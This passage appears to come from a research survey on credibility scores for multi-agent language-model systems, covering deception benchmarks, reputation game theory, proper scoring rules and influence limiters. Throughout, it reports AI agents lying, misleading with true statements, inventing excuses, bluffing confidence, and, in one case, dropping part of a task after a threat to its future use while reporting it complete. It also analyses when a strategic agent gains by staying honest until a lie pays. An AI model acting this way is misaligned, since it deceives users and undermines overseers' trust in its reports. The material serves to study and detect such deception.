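A score based on agreement can therefore punish the most accurate agent in the group. Suppose four agents share a model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a fifth, independent agent answers 90% correctly. The four always agree, so they get perfect scores. The fifth agrees with them when both are right (72% of the time) or both are wrong (2%), so its score is 0.74. On 18 questions out of 100, it is the only agent with the right answer, and it loses credibility each time. It could get a perfect score by copying the others, but the group would then lose the only agent that can correct their shared mistakes.

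*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case of this kind, in which a group of agents interpreted a medical image. Only one of the three specialist agents was right. The coordinating agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but chose the other answer because two of the three specialists supported it. If the group had then scored its members by agreement, the specialist that read the image correctly would have had less weight in the next case.

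Discussion can make agreement even less informative. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were more likely to give up a correct answer when their peers agreed on a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer when their peers were right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a single confident error early in a discussion can produce many votes that depend on it. A group that scores by agreement should at least collect the answers before the agents see each other's. Methods known as peer prediction compare the answers in subtler ways than checking whether they match.

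### Telling lies from mistakes

The six signals can show at most that a statement was false, not that the agent knew it was false. For instance, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model may be wrong about events after its training data ends. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks only for "knowing falsehoods", and the evidence it accepts includes a document or tool result in the conversation that clearly states the truth.

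Researchers can also ask the model, as KnownLieBench does with its neutral question before each conversation. Models answered correctly in 90% to 99% of cases. But the question covers only what the company owes the customer, and an agent might still invent a fee or a deadline. In about a third of the cases counted as lies under the incentive alone, the agent did tell the customer at some point what the company owed. Excluding those cases lowers the average lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with full transcripts.

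*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to lie, then asks it about the same proposition three times without pressure. It counts the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model states in the later answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) shows a model its own answer in a new conversation, without the instructions that led to it, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

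In longer tasks, whether a false claim is deceptive depends on when the agent makes it. An agent in AgentDecept writes each message before its tools run, so it can't know about a tool error until its next message. If it announces success and then receives the error, it has made a mistake, but if it repeats the claim after that, it is deceiving the user.

A simpler method is to ask agents whether they lied. In *WOLF* (2025), which uses the party game Werewolf, each speaker privately labels its own statements as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues also asked agents after each conversation whether they had said anything they believed to be false. Among conversations that did contain a false claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted it in 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 18%. A score based on these admissions would penalize the more candid model.

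Some models also write out their reasoning before they speak, and this reasoning shows that it can be hard to separate a lie from a mistake. Taraz and colleagues found 41 agents that made false claims, and 20 of these had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Of these 20, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 of them ended up treating the claim as true. These still count as lies in this report, because the agents had every reason to know the claims were false.

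Most of these methods require control over the agent being tested. A manufacturer cannot restart another company's adviser in a fresh conversation or read its reasoning, and an adviser that expects the neutral question can lie in answer to that too. Outside the laboratory, credibility scores will therefore mostly treat lies and mistakes alike.

### What to divide by

A deception rate also depends on which cases researchers leave out. AgentDecept gave each of nine models 477 tasks that put some pressure on it to misreport. A case stayed undecided if the judging failed or if the judge's three verdicts had no majority for "deceptive" or "not deceptive". The published rate is the share of decided cases judged deceptive. The table gives this rate for three of the models, with two alternatives calculated from the same counts.

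| Model | Deceptive | Undecided | Share of decided cases | Share of all 477 | Share if every undecided case was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 63 | 15.0% | 13.0% | 26.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 66 | 12 | 14.2% | 13.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 72 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 16.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears more deceptive than GLM 5.3 FlashX if undecided cases are left out, but less deceptive if they are counted as honest. GPT-6 Astra does very well on both measures, but it also had the most undecided cases. The last column is based on an extreme assumption, and nothing suggests that it is close to the truth. Still, anyone designing a credibility score must also decide how to count undecided cases. If the score ignores them, an agent can protect its score by making its honesty hard to judge.

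Deception rates per task and per statement are also not comparable. AgentDecept counts a whole task as deceptive if it contains at least one uncorrected misleading report, and its tasks took 16 turns on average. If an agent had a 1% chance of deceiving the user on each turn, independently of the other turns, about 15% of its 16-turn tasks would count as deceptive.

### Misleading truths

An agent can avoid all of these checks by misleading the group with true statements. Taraz and colleagues set up their simulated company to tempt agents to do this. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each told a friend in confidence that they don't want to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents can read these messages and have been told to keep them private, while a chairing agent keeps asking why they want the task without Bob.

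Of 140 agents on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the group using only true statements, for example by giving a real but minor consideration as the reason for their choice. A score that falls only when a statement proves false would have caught at most 30% of the 135 agents, although 79% were deceptive. In a variant with stricter confidentiality rules, adding an instruction never to lie made no clear difference to either kind of deception.

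A second experiment shows that an accurate record can fail to reveal an excuse. Alice wants to avoid Bob. A colleague called George asks her agent whether she is free at 4pm, and shortly afterwards Bob proposes his project's first meeting for the same time. As Alice's agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used George's request as an excuse to avoid Bob's project in eight of ten runs. Anyone who checked Alice's calendar would have found the appointment with George. The researchers identified the excuse by also running the experiment without Alice's wish to avoid Bob, and in those runs the agent usually asked George to move. A group that sees only one version of events can't make this comparison.

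Researchers have paid little attention to deception that involves no false statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks in *From Hallucination to Scheming* and found that all of them test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and only three test for true but misleading statements. They explain that a test for omissions has to specify what the agent should have said, and a test for misleading truths has to judge what the listener would infer.

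An omission is easier to catch when the task defines what a complete report contains. In one AgentDecept task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions but gave up on the removals after a notice threatening its future use, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. The judge could compare this report with the original request. The manufacturer could set a similar standard by asking each adviser to list every late delivery it knows of and confirm that the list is complete. An adviser that leaves one out has then made a false statement, which the group can mark as a lie if a log later shows that the adviser had seen the delivery record.

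## When does honesty pay for an agent that wants influence?

A checker that catches only some lies may still give agents a reason to lie less, depending on what they want. An agent that values influence will compare what it gains from a lie today with the influence it may lose later.

### The price of a lie

Suppose a lie gains the agent G at once. The group catches the lie with probability p, and then takes away influence that is worth v to the agent in every later round. The agent values each round at a fraction d of the one before. It may be impatient, or the group may break up (if each round has a 10% chance of being the last, d is 0.9). The lost influence is worth dv in the next round, d²v in the round after that, and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). Honesty therefore pays when

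G < p × d × v / (1 − d)

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and v = 1, the agent's future influence is worth 9. If it lies, it has an even chance of losing all of that, so it does better by being honest when the lie would gain it less than 4.5. Below that threshold, lying repeatedly is also worse than honesty if the possible gain is the same in every round.

This bound is optimistic because it assumes that the group never forgives. With the forgetting factor of 0.9 described earlier, the loss of influence shrinks by a tenth each round, and the bound falls from 4.5 to 2.4. Slow checks also weaken deterrence. If the loss starts ten rounds later than in the basic case, the bound falls from 4.5 to 1.6, and the agent can tell more lies in the meantime.

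False alarms greatly weaken the incentive to be honest. The checker from the previous section catches 80% of lies but also flags 10% of truths. If a single flag permanently ends an agent's influence, these false alarms lower the bound from 7.2 to 3.3, because an honest agent will probably lose its influence before long anyway and so has less to protect. If an agent misleads the group using only true statements, p is close to zero, so the threat of a lower score hardly deters it.

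### Last rounds, rare stakes and short lives

In the last round, the agent has no future influence to lose, so it benefits from any lie that brings an immediate gain. If everyone knows which round is last, listeners will ignore the agent in that round because they expect it to lie. Influence in the last round is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

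*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows how reputation can survive in a game with a known end. It adds a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs to a game in which a chain store faces one potential competitor after another. In a group of agents, if listeners think an agent might be one that always tells the truth, a dishonest agent can gain by telling the truth, at least for a while.

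A rare high stake has much the same effect as a last round. Suppose an agent could gain 1 by lying in 99 rounds out of 100, and 20 in the remaining one. With a bound of 4.5, it is honest in the 99 low-stakes rounds and lies in the high-stakes one, and its score stays close to perfect until then. Better checking can't prevent that lie, because even certain detection raises the bound only to 9. A longer future could prevent it, because with d = 0.98 and the original 50% chance of detection, the bound rises to 24.5, which is above 20.

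Many language-model agents run for one task and then stop. Such an agent has no later rounds, so d is zero unless the agent cares about what happens after it stops. Its operator may care if the score belongs to the operator and carries over between tasks. The score then gives the operator a reason to instruct its agents to be honest, but it deters the agents from deception only through those instructions.

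An agent that can return under a new name risks only the influence it has beyond a newcomer's. Under exponential weighting, an agent never has more influence than a newcomer, so one that can return this way risks no influence by deceiving others.

### Honest until a lie is worth it

So far, we have assumed that influence is worth the same to the agent in every round. If it isn't, a hostile agent may protect its score so it can use it later. This happens in Sobel's model, where the speaker is either a friend or an opponent. According to *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an opponent in that model sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

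Suppose the manufacturer from the first section places seven small weekly orders worth 1 each and then a large one worth 20. A hostile adviser gains the value of an order if it goes to the worse supplier and loses the same amount if it goes to the better one. The manufacturer follows the adviser until it catches a lie, which it always does after the delivery. If the adviser lies in the first week, it gains 1 and loses all its influence. If it waits, it loses 1 in each of the first seven weeks but gains 20 in the eighth. With d = 0.9, waiting is worth about 4.3 in total, which is more than the 1 it gains by lying immediately, so it should wait.

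After seven true reports, the adviser's beta score is 8/9, or 0.89. But a hostile adviser that waits until the eighth report to lie has the same record as an honest one, so the record doesn't show which kind it is. If three of the five advisers are honest and always right, the probability that the eighth report is true is still 60% rather than 89%.

The manufacturer would do better if it trusted advisers less to begin with. Suppose only 40 out of 100 advisers are honest. If all 60 hostile advisers wait, the manufacturer should reject their advice on the large order, and they will have given up the small gains for nothing. Those who wait can succeed only if at least 20 other hostile advisers have already lied and lost their credibility, because honest advisers then make up at least half of those with a clean record. So some hostile advisers lie early while others build a reputation, and the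 early lies make the record informative.

In this example, a single false report proves that an adviser is hostile. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to speakers whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move the price of an asset. Because honest speakers are now sometimes wrong, a false announcement no longer proves dishonesty, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

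Honest mistakes make lies harder to detect. Suppose honest agents are wrong 20% of the time, and a dishonest agent is equally well informed but reports the opposite of what it believes in one statement out of five, at random. The dishonest agent is wrong only 32% of the time, because some of its lies turn out to be true. Each false statement multiplies the odds that the agent is dishonest by 0.32/0.20, or 1.6, and each true one by 0.85. Starting from even odds, the group would need about 75 statements on average, about 15 of them lies, to be 95% sure that the agent is dishonest. A liar that watches its own score could delay detection by lying less whenever suspicion rises. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insider trading may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify, which amounts to reducing G because p is too low.

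### Honest agents that hide what they know

Reputation can make even a well-meaning agent lie. In Morris's model, an adviser has some information about which of two choices is right. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes the same choice. After each decision, the decision maker learns which choice was right and updates its opinion of the adviser.

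Suppose 60% of advisers are good, and their information is right 80% of the time. Bad advisers always recommend supplier B. One week, a good adviser has evidence that B is better. If it recommends B and is right, the manufacturer's estimate of the probability that it is good falls from 60% to 55%, because bad advisers recommend B more often than good ones do. If it is wrong, the estimate falls to 23%. If it recommends A instead, the manufacturer will be certain that it is good, because bad advisers never recommend A.

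The good adviser may want that reputation for unselfish reasons. If the manufacturer thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is good, the adviser's next recommendation of B will leave it only 63% confident that B is right, compared with 80% if the adviser had a perfect reputation. The adviser may therefore give bad advice now so that the manufacturer will listen to its good advice later. But a manufacturer that understands this will stop believing recommendations of A, too. Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

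Morris distinguishes three effects of judging advisers by their past advice: it makes bad advisers less biased, helps the decision maker find out who is good, and may stop good advisers from being sincere. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so a decision maker might sometimes do better if it could commit to ignoring past advice. A fixed scoring formula is a partial commitment of this kind. The beta score depends only on whether a statement was true, so it would rise after a correct recommendation of B. This protects the sincere adviser, but the group loses evidence about which agents are biased.

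Scoring agents only on accuracy creates a different problem. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert that doesn't care what is decided and only wants to appear well informed. They found that the expert typically doesn't want to report its information truthfully, and can credibly communicate only part of it.

Suppose 90% of deliveries arrive on time, and an expert has private information that is right 70% of the time. When that information points to a late delivery, the chance of one rises only from 10% to 21%, because late deliveries are rare. If the expert says "late", it will probably be wrong and look incompetent, so it says "on time", and the manufacturer doesn't learn that the risk has doubled.

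In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), the strength of the expert's information varies continuously, but the expert sends at most two different messages in equilibrium, even though it can send any message. This suggests that agents asked for a confidence level won't report it honestly unless the group also changes how it scores them.

People don't follow these theories exactly. In a laboratory experiment, *Looking into Crystal Balls* found that many reports were truthful even when the reporter would have done better by misreporting. The people judging the reporters also overreacted to accuracy, because they mistook it for truthfulness. This error reduced the incentive to misreport and improved communication.

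### Paid to sound confident

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. In the game, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent a fee to do it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It gets the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how honest or how able the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

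Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that every report of high confidence was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. Bluffing would then not reduce her trust in the agent, so the agent should bluff. A failure can damage the agent's reputation only if the user already suspects that some agents bluff.

The deterrence condition reappears in the cases where one failure would lose the user's trust. The agent then compares today's fee with the risk of losing the next one. With the numbers from Arghal and colleagues' experiments, it should bluff on every hard task if today's fee makes up more than 46% of what it cares about. Below this threshold, it should still bluff on some hard tasks, and it does not bluff less if it becomes more patient. Instead, the user becomes more or less forgiving until the agent is again indifferent between bluffing and honesty.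 The simple condition leaves this out because it treats the penalty for a failure as fixed, while a strategic user adjusts the penalty to how often she expects agents to bluff.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true probability of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

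Where the theory predicts that the agent should always bluff, the model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. It apparently held back more because it misjudged the user than because it preferred honesty. It predicted that she would accept a high-confidence report only 68% of the time, when she always would. It also predicted that it would lose future fees in cases where its reputation was safe. A model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might bluff more.

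The same thing happened with real maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 points inside it. Its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

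Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed reports like the model's in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent misreports, 71% of this loss would remain, because correcting for exaggeration can't restore information the agent never provided.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

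The user in the Confidence Game can only accept or reject the agent. A group with credibility scores can also decide how much an agent's score changes after each report, so it may be able to choose a formula that makes honesty the agent's best strategy. Computer scientists call such a formula *incentive compatible*.

Suppose an agent thinks a delivery has a 70% chance of arriving on time, and the group asks it for this probability. After the deadline, the group records the outcome as 1 if the delivery was on time and 0 if it wasn't, then measures how far the forecast was from that number. The table shows the average error the agent should expect for different reported probabilities.

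| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the group uses the absolute error, the agent does best to claim certainty. It has a 70% chance of a perfect score and a 30% chance of an error of 1, which gives an expected error of 0.30. If it reports honestly, it expects 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Squaring the errors changes this, because one large error then costs more than several small ones. In general, for an agent that believes b and reports r,

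expected squared error = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The first part is the uncertainty the agent can't avoid, and the second is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if the agent reports what it believes.

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report gives an agent a better expected score than its true belief does, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives it a worse one. The squared error (the Brier score) is strictly proper, but the absolute error is not. The scores in earlier sections that count true and false statements are not strictly proper either, because an agent that is 51% sure of an on-time delivery will make the same statement as one that is 99% sure.

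### From a proper score to influence

An agent that wants influence cares about its score only because of the weight the score gives it. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies systems that multiply each expert's weight by some factor after every outcome. It proves that such a system is incentive compatible exactly when the factor is itself a proper scoring rule. For example, the group could multiply each weight by 1 minus half the squared error. With such a factor, experts who collude to maximise their total weight also do best if each reports honestly.

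The proof assumes that experts care only about their expected weight, have no interest in what the group decides, and are always checked against the true outcome. The kind of error the group wants to minimise also matters. In one of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's examples, one expert gives an event a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. Together they clearly favour the event, but if the weights depend on absolute errors, the first expert reports 0% and the group sees a tie.

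Groups that care about the absolute error could still use a proper scoring rule to set the weights, but they would lose accuracy. With honest experts, a group that chooses at random in proportion to the weights can do almost as well as its best expert in the long run, because its average *regret* per round (the difference between its total loss and the best expert's, divided by the number of rounds) shrinks to zero. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero when experts are selfish and the loss is the absolute error.

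The reason is that a strictly proper rule gives more weight to an expert that always says 50% than to one that is always certain but right only every other time, even though both have the same average absolute error. The group may therefore follow the wrong one. But these are worst cases. In a simulation with ten experts, the group's loss under the proper rules was only about 2% above the best expert's after 10,000 rounds. Under the standard rule, which led the experts to exaggerate, it was 15% to 20% higher.

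A proper score can also stop rewarding honesty if the group converts it into exponential weights. Suppose each agent's weight is multiplied by one half raised to the power of its squared error, so that an error of 1 halves the weight. An agent that believes a claim is 70% likely and reports 70% expects to keep 87.1% of its weight. If it reports 77%, it expects to keep 87.4%. Exponential weights penalize large errors too little. The first error of 1 removes half of an agent's original weight, but the second removes only a quarter, so the agent can gain by taking some extra risk.

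Bayesian updating fails more badly. It multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that the agent gave to what happened. This probability is the exponential of the agent's logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but exponentiating it removes the incentive to be honest. An agent that believes 70% expects to keep 58% of its weight if it is honest (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and 70% if it claims to be certain. Bayes' rule is the right way to learn from honest agents, but it gives agents that want weight a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes a simple remedy of using only updates that are linear in the loss, so that an agent maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss.

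*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) identifies a further problem with Roughgarden and Schrijvers's result, which is about weights before they are converted into shares of the total. Agents should care about their shares, because nobody gains influence if the group doubles everyone's weight.

Converting weights into shares of the total can make lying advantageous again. Suppose one agent thinks an event has a 50% chance, and two others report that it will certainly not happen. All three start with equal weights, and the group multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the squared error. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so the first agent's remaining weight makes up a larger share of the total. The first agent therefore benefits from being more accurate in that case, and its best report is about 53%. Its advantage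 over reporting 50% is less than 0.0002 of the total influence here.

Freeman and colleagues solved this with a rule that updates the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − average error))

Here η is a learning rate of at most 0.5, and the average error is weighted by the agents' shares. Suppose five agents have a share of 0.2 each, η is 0.5, and one agent has a squared error of 0.09 while the others have 0.49. The average is 0.41, so the first agent's share rises to 0.232 and each of the others' shares falls to 0.192. The new shares still add up to 1, so they don't need rescaling. An agent's report affects its expected share only through its expected error, so with a proper score the agent maximizes its expected share by reporting what it believes.

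The group loses little accuracy in exchange for this honesty. The regret after T rounds with K agents is at most 2√(T ln K). For five agents, this bound is about 0.25 per round after 100 rounds and 0.025 after 10,000. Freeman and colleagues also tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from an online contest. Given the same forecasts, it did almost exactly as well as a standard algorithm that is not incentive compatible. If the agents had responded to incentives, the standard algorithm might have received worse forecasts.

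### Agents that plan ahead

The guarantee covers only agents that want as much influence as possible in the next round. This is an odd assumption for a theory of reputation, because the deterrence condition depends on agents caring about later rounds. An agent that looks further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting under Freeman and colleagues' rule, though only by a negligible amount in the examples they found.

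They therefore proposed a second method, a lottery after every round. The smaller an agent's error compared with the average, the higher its chance of winning. In the example with five agents, the one with the smaller error would have a 26.4% chance and each of the others 18.4%. The group then follows the agent that has won the most lotteries so far. Freeman and colleagues proved that even an agent that plans ahead should be honest, because an honest report always gives it the best chance of winning the current lottery, and one more win can only help it later. They could not prove that the average regret shrinks to zero.

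Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved both truthfulness and low regret for a version that reruns the lotteries for all past rounds before each new decision. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds times the number of agents, so the regret per round becomes small in the long run. These guarantees hold whichever future round or combination of rounds the agents care about. They also found a truthful method for groups that consult only one agent per round, though such a group learns more slowly because it doesn't see the other agents' forecasts.

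The proof assumes *belief independence*, meaning that each agent believes the outcome and the other agents' reports in one round are independent of those in other rounds. This is plausible for forecasters who submit their numbers separately but doubtful for agents that talk to each other, because an agent's message today may change what the others report tomorrow. If an agent can persuade its rivals of something false, it may accept a worse score now so that they make larger errors later.

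### Agents that care about the decision

The incentive-compatible rules above also assume that the agents have no stake in what the group decides. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier work on scoring rules found that some guarantees of honesty fail when the forecaster has a vested interest. The hostile advisers in the supplier example have such an interest.

The squared error shows how much this matters. Suppose an adviser gains g for every unit by which it raises its reported probability, because a higher report makes the group more likely to choose its favourite supplier. Each unit of squared error costs the adviser k in future influence. If it exaggerates by x, it gains gx and expects to lose kx², so its best exaggeration is

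x = g / (2k)

With g = 1 and k = 5, an adviser that believes 70% reports 80%. If its future influence is ten times as valuable, it reports 71%. A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it, because a squared penalty is almost zero for a small enough lie. Agents would be completely honest below some threshold, as the deterrence condition at the start of this section suggested, only if the group were as likely to catch a small lie as a large one and punished both equally.

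If every agent had the same known interest, the group could subtract the exaggeration and recover the truth. But the manufacturer doesn't know which advisers are hostile, so subtracting from every report would distort the honest ones. In the last round k is zero again, so a hostile adviser should report 100%.

### Limiting what a liar can do

A group that can't make hostile agents honest can still limit the damage they do. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a way to do this for recommender systems, where sellers may create fake users to praise their products. Their approach, outlined in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, combines two older ideas: paying participants according to how much they improve the group's forecast, as prediction markets do, and limiting each participant's influence on it, as online learning algorithms do.

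The agents report one after another, and each moves the group's forecast part of the way towards its own. An agent with a reputation of 0.2 can move it a fifth of the way. If the group's forecast for an on-time delivery is 50% and this agent reports 90%, the forecast rises to 58%. If the parts arrive on time, the agent's squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the earlier forecast. The system adds a fifth of the difference to the agent's reputation, which rises to 0.248. If the parts are late, the agent's error is 0.81 and its reputation falls to 0.088.

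With this formula, an agent that makes the forecast worse loses at least as much reputation as the harm it does, and one that improves the forecast never gains more reputation than the improvement. In the late case, the group's squared error rises by 0.086 and the agent loses 0.112. Reputation can't fall below zero, so an agent's net harm over all rounds can't exceed its starting reputation. If a seller creates 100 fake users that each start with 0.001, their total net harm is at most 0.1, even if they work together and lie whenever it suits them.

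The method also handles copying well. An agent that repeats the current forecast doesn't move it and earns no reputation. If six agents run on the same model and give the same answer, they don't all get full credit, though the credit each one gets depends on who speaks first.

To get this protection, the group must also largely ignore honest newcomers. According to a summary of Resnick and Sami's later work by IGERT, an American research training programme, any recommender algorithm that is robust against n fake raters must discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater in the worst case. The logarithm follows from the formula, which lets a newcomer's reputation at most double in each round. A newcomer that starts at 0.001 therefore needs at least ten rounds to gain full influence, and it needs 33 if each report improves on the previous forecast by 0.24, as in the example.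 Protecting the group against twice as many fake users means halving the starting reputation, which adds only a few more rounds.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a related guarantee for users who must decide whether to interact with one another. The guarantee limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss per honest user doesn't depend on the number of users. It holds for every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups want incompatible things.

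Guarantees like the influence limiter's rely on filtering, so they hold even for agents that no penalty would deter. But the influence limiter counts an error on a small order as much as an error on a large one. The hostile adviser in the earlier example could build its reputation on seven small orders and use it to do harm on the one worth 20. The manufacturer could weight each error by the value of the order, but the formula requires errors no larger than 1, so errors on the large order would have a weight of 1 and errors on each small order a weight of 0.05. An adviser's starting reputation would then limit the net harm it could do in money terms, but honest advisers would gain influence very slowly from small orders and have little when the large order came.

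## Do groups decide better when credible agents count for more?

The influence limiter's guarantee covers the worst case. It doesn't show how much a team of language-model agents gains in practice by giving its credible members more weight. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on teams in which liars outnumbered honest agents.

### Three liars against two honest agents

Each team had five agents, all running on the same small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5). Two were honest and three had instructions to introduce subtle errors undetected. In most of the experiments, the agents drafted answers, exchanged them with some of their teammates and could then revise them. A separate language model, the coordinator, read the five answers along with the agents' credibility scores and wrote the team's final answer.

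A judge, GPT-4o mini, graded that answer with a reward between −1 and 1. The system then updated each agent's score:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

Ebrahimi and colleagues set the learning rate η to 0.1. The five contributions add up to 1, and each measures how much an agent shaped the answer, for better or worse. An agent that talks its teammates into an error has a high contribution and loses credibility for it.

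Suppose an adversarial agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5, the team's answer is completely wrong, and the judge puts the agent's contribution at 0.4. The agent's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4), or 0.48. After 20 such rounds, it is about 0.22.

At this rate, the honest agents would gain control slowly. If the team simply added up scores, the two honest agents would outweigh the three adversaries only once their scores were more than 1.5 times as high as the adversaries' scores. If each adversary contributed 0.3 to every wrong answer and each honest agent 0.05, the team would have to give 16 wrong answers before the honest pair could win a vote.

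The paper's worked examples fit a slightly different rule from the published formula, one that subtracts the average contribution of 0.2 before multiplying. Under that rule, the adversary above would fall to 0.33 after 20 rounds instead of 0.22. The difference matters more for an agent that had no part in a wrong answer, because its score stays the same under the published formula but rises under the other rule.

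Ebrahimi and colleagues measured contributions in two ways. If the agents don't talk to each other, the system can use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. For each agent, the system calculates how the reward changes when that agent's answer is added to every possible sub-team of the others, then takes a weighted average of these changes. With five agents, it must grade the combined answers of 31 sub-teams for every question. If the agents do talk, removing one would also change what the others say, so each sub-team would need a new conversation. The judge instead reads the log of messages and estimates the contributions directly. The two methods produced similar patterns of scores.

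Groups did better when the coordinator used credibility scores than when the same coordinator worked without them, in nearly every combination of model, task and communication pattern. Most of the gains were between 5 and 26 percentage points. The largest was 51 points, for Llama agents answering open-ended research questions. However, one team of Mistral agents did 7 points worse with scores on the same kind of question.

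When the agents answered separately, the scores raised accuracy by only about 2 to 6 points. Adversaries did less harm in this setup because they could not persuade other agents to abandon correct answers, so there was less for the scores to correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, separate Llama agents without scores got 54% right, while Llama agents that talked and had scores got 47.5%. On MATH, a harder set, the separate agents got 27% and the agents that talked and had scores got 40%. The comparison is rough because the two setups also combined answers differently, but it suggests that keeping agents apart can sometimes help more than scoring them.

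Credibility scores also made a team less sensitive to the number of liars on multiple-choice questions in maths and statistics, but its accuracy was close to chance, so it had little room to fall. The team stayed at about 31% accuracy whether it contained one adversary or four, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. Random guessing would get about 25%, because the questions have four options.

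### When the judge gets it wrong

On GSM8K, a plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring, which is surprising for teams with a dishonest majority. The vote benefited when some adversaries ended up giving the right answer, either because the honest agents had persuaded them or to hide what they were doing after misleading others. The coordinator relied on credibility scores, which sometimes favoured the adversaries because the judge had difficulty working out who had contributed what to a chain of mathematical reasoning.

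One published example shows such an error. The correct answer was D, but the team answered C. An agent that had answered C throughout kept its score. The judge gave the largest share of the blame to an agent whose last answer was D, so only that agent lost credibility.

The choice of judge therefore matters a lot. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2, the accuracy of their best GSM8K team fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes failed to follow the format and returned two contributions for a team of five.

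On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to faulty code, though it had a reference solution and a set of tests for each problem. A single Llama agent solved 32% of a sample of 50 problems before it talked to the others and 16% afterwards. The coordinator with credibility scores solved 16% or 12%, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

A stronger judge might fix this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task. This objection applies less where checking an answer is easier than producing one, or where the evidence appears without a judge, as when the manufacturer's parts arrive late.

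The adversaries were following instructions, so the study tests filtering, not deterrence. The system also hid the judge's numbers from all the agents so that none could game them.

### When the crowd supplies the evidence

Some groups have no judge and must wait a long time for an outcome they can check. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a group, in which 100 language-model agents decide which of two scientific theories deserves more resources. The researchers arbitrarily chose one theory to be true, and it progresses slightly faster than the other with the same resources. The agents see only a noisy measure of each theory's progress, and in some versions a theory's popularity makes its progress look better than it is. At the start, 70 agents support the false theory.

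The study compares four ways to turn the agents' opinions into a decision:

| Mechanism | An agent's influence | What agents see besides progress |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | Equal for all | Nothing |
| Social-media upvotes | Equal for all | Each theory's popularity |
| Staking | Depends on wealth, which grows when the agent's theory progresses | Popularity weighted by wealth |
| Credibility Governance | Depends on credibility | Recent gains in support from credible agents |

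Under the last mechanism, an agent's weight is its confidence multiplied by e^(2c), where c is its credibility. All agents start with c = 1. An agent whose credibility rises to 1.5 has 2.7 times the weight of an equally confident agent still at 1, so even a small difference in credibility has a large effect on influence.

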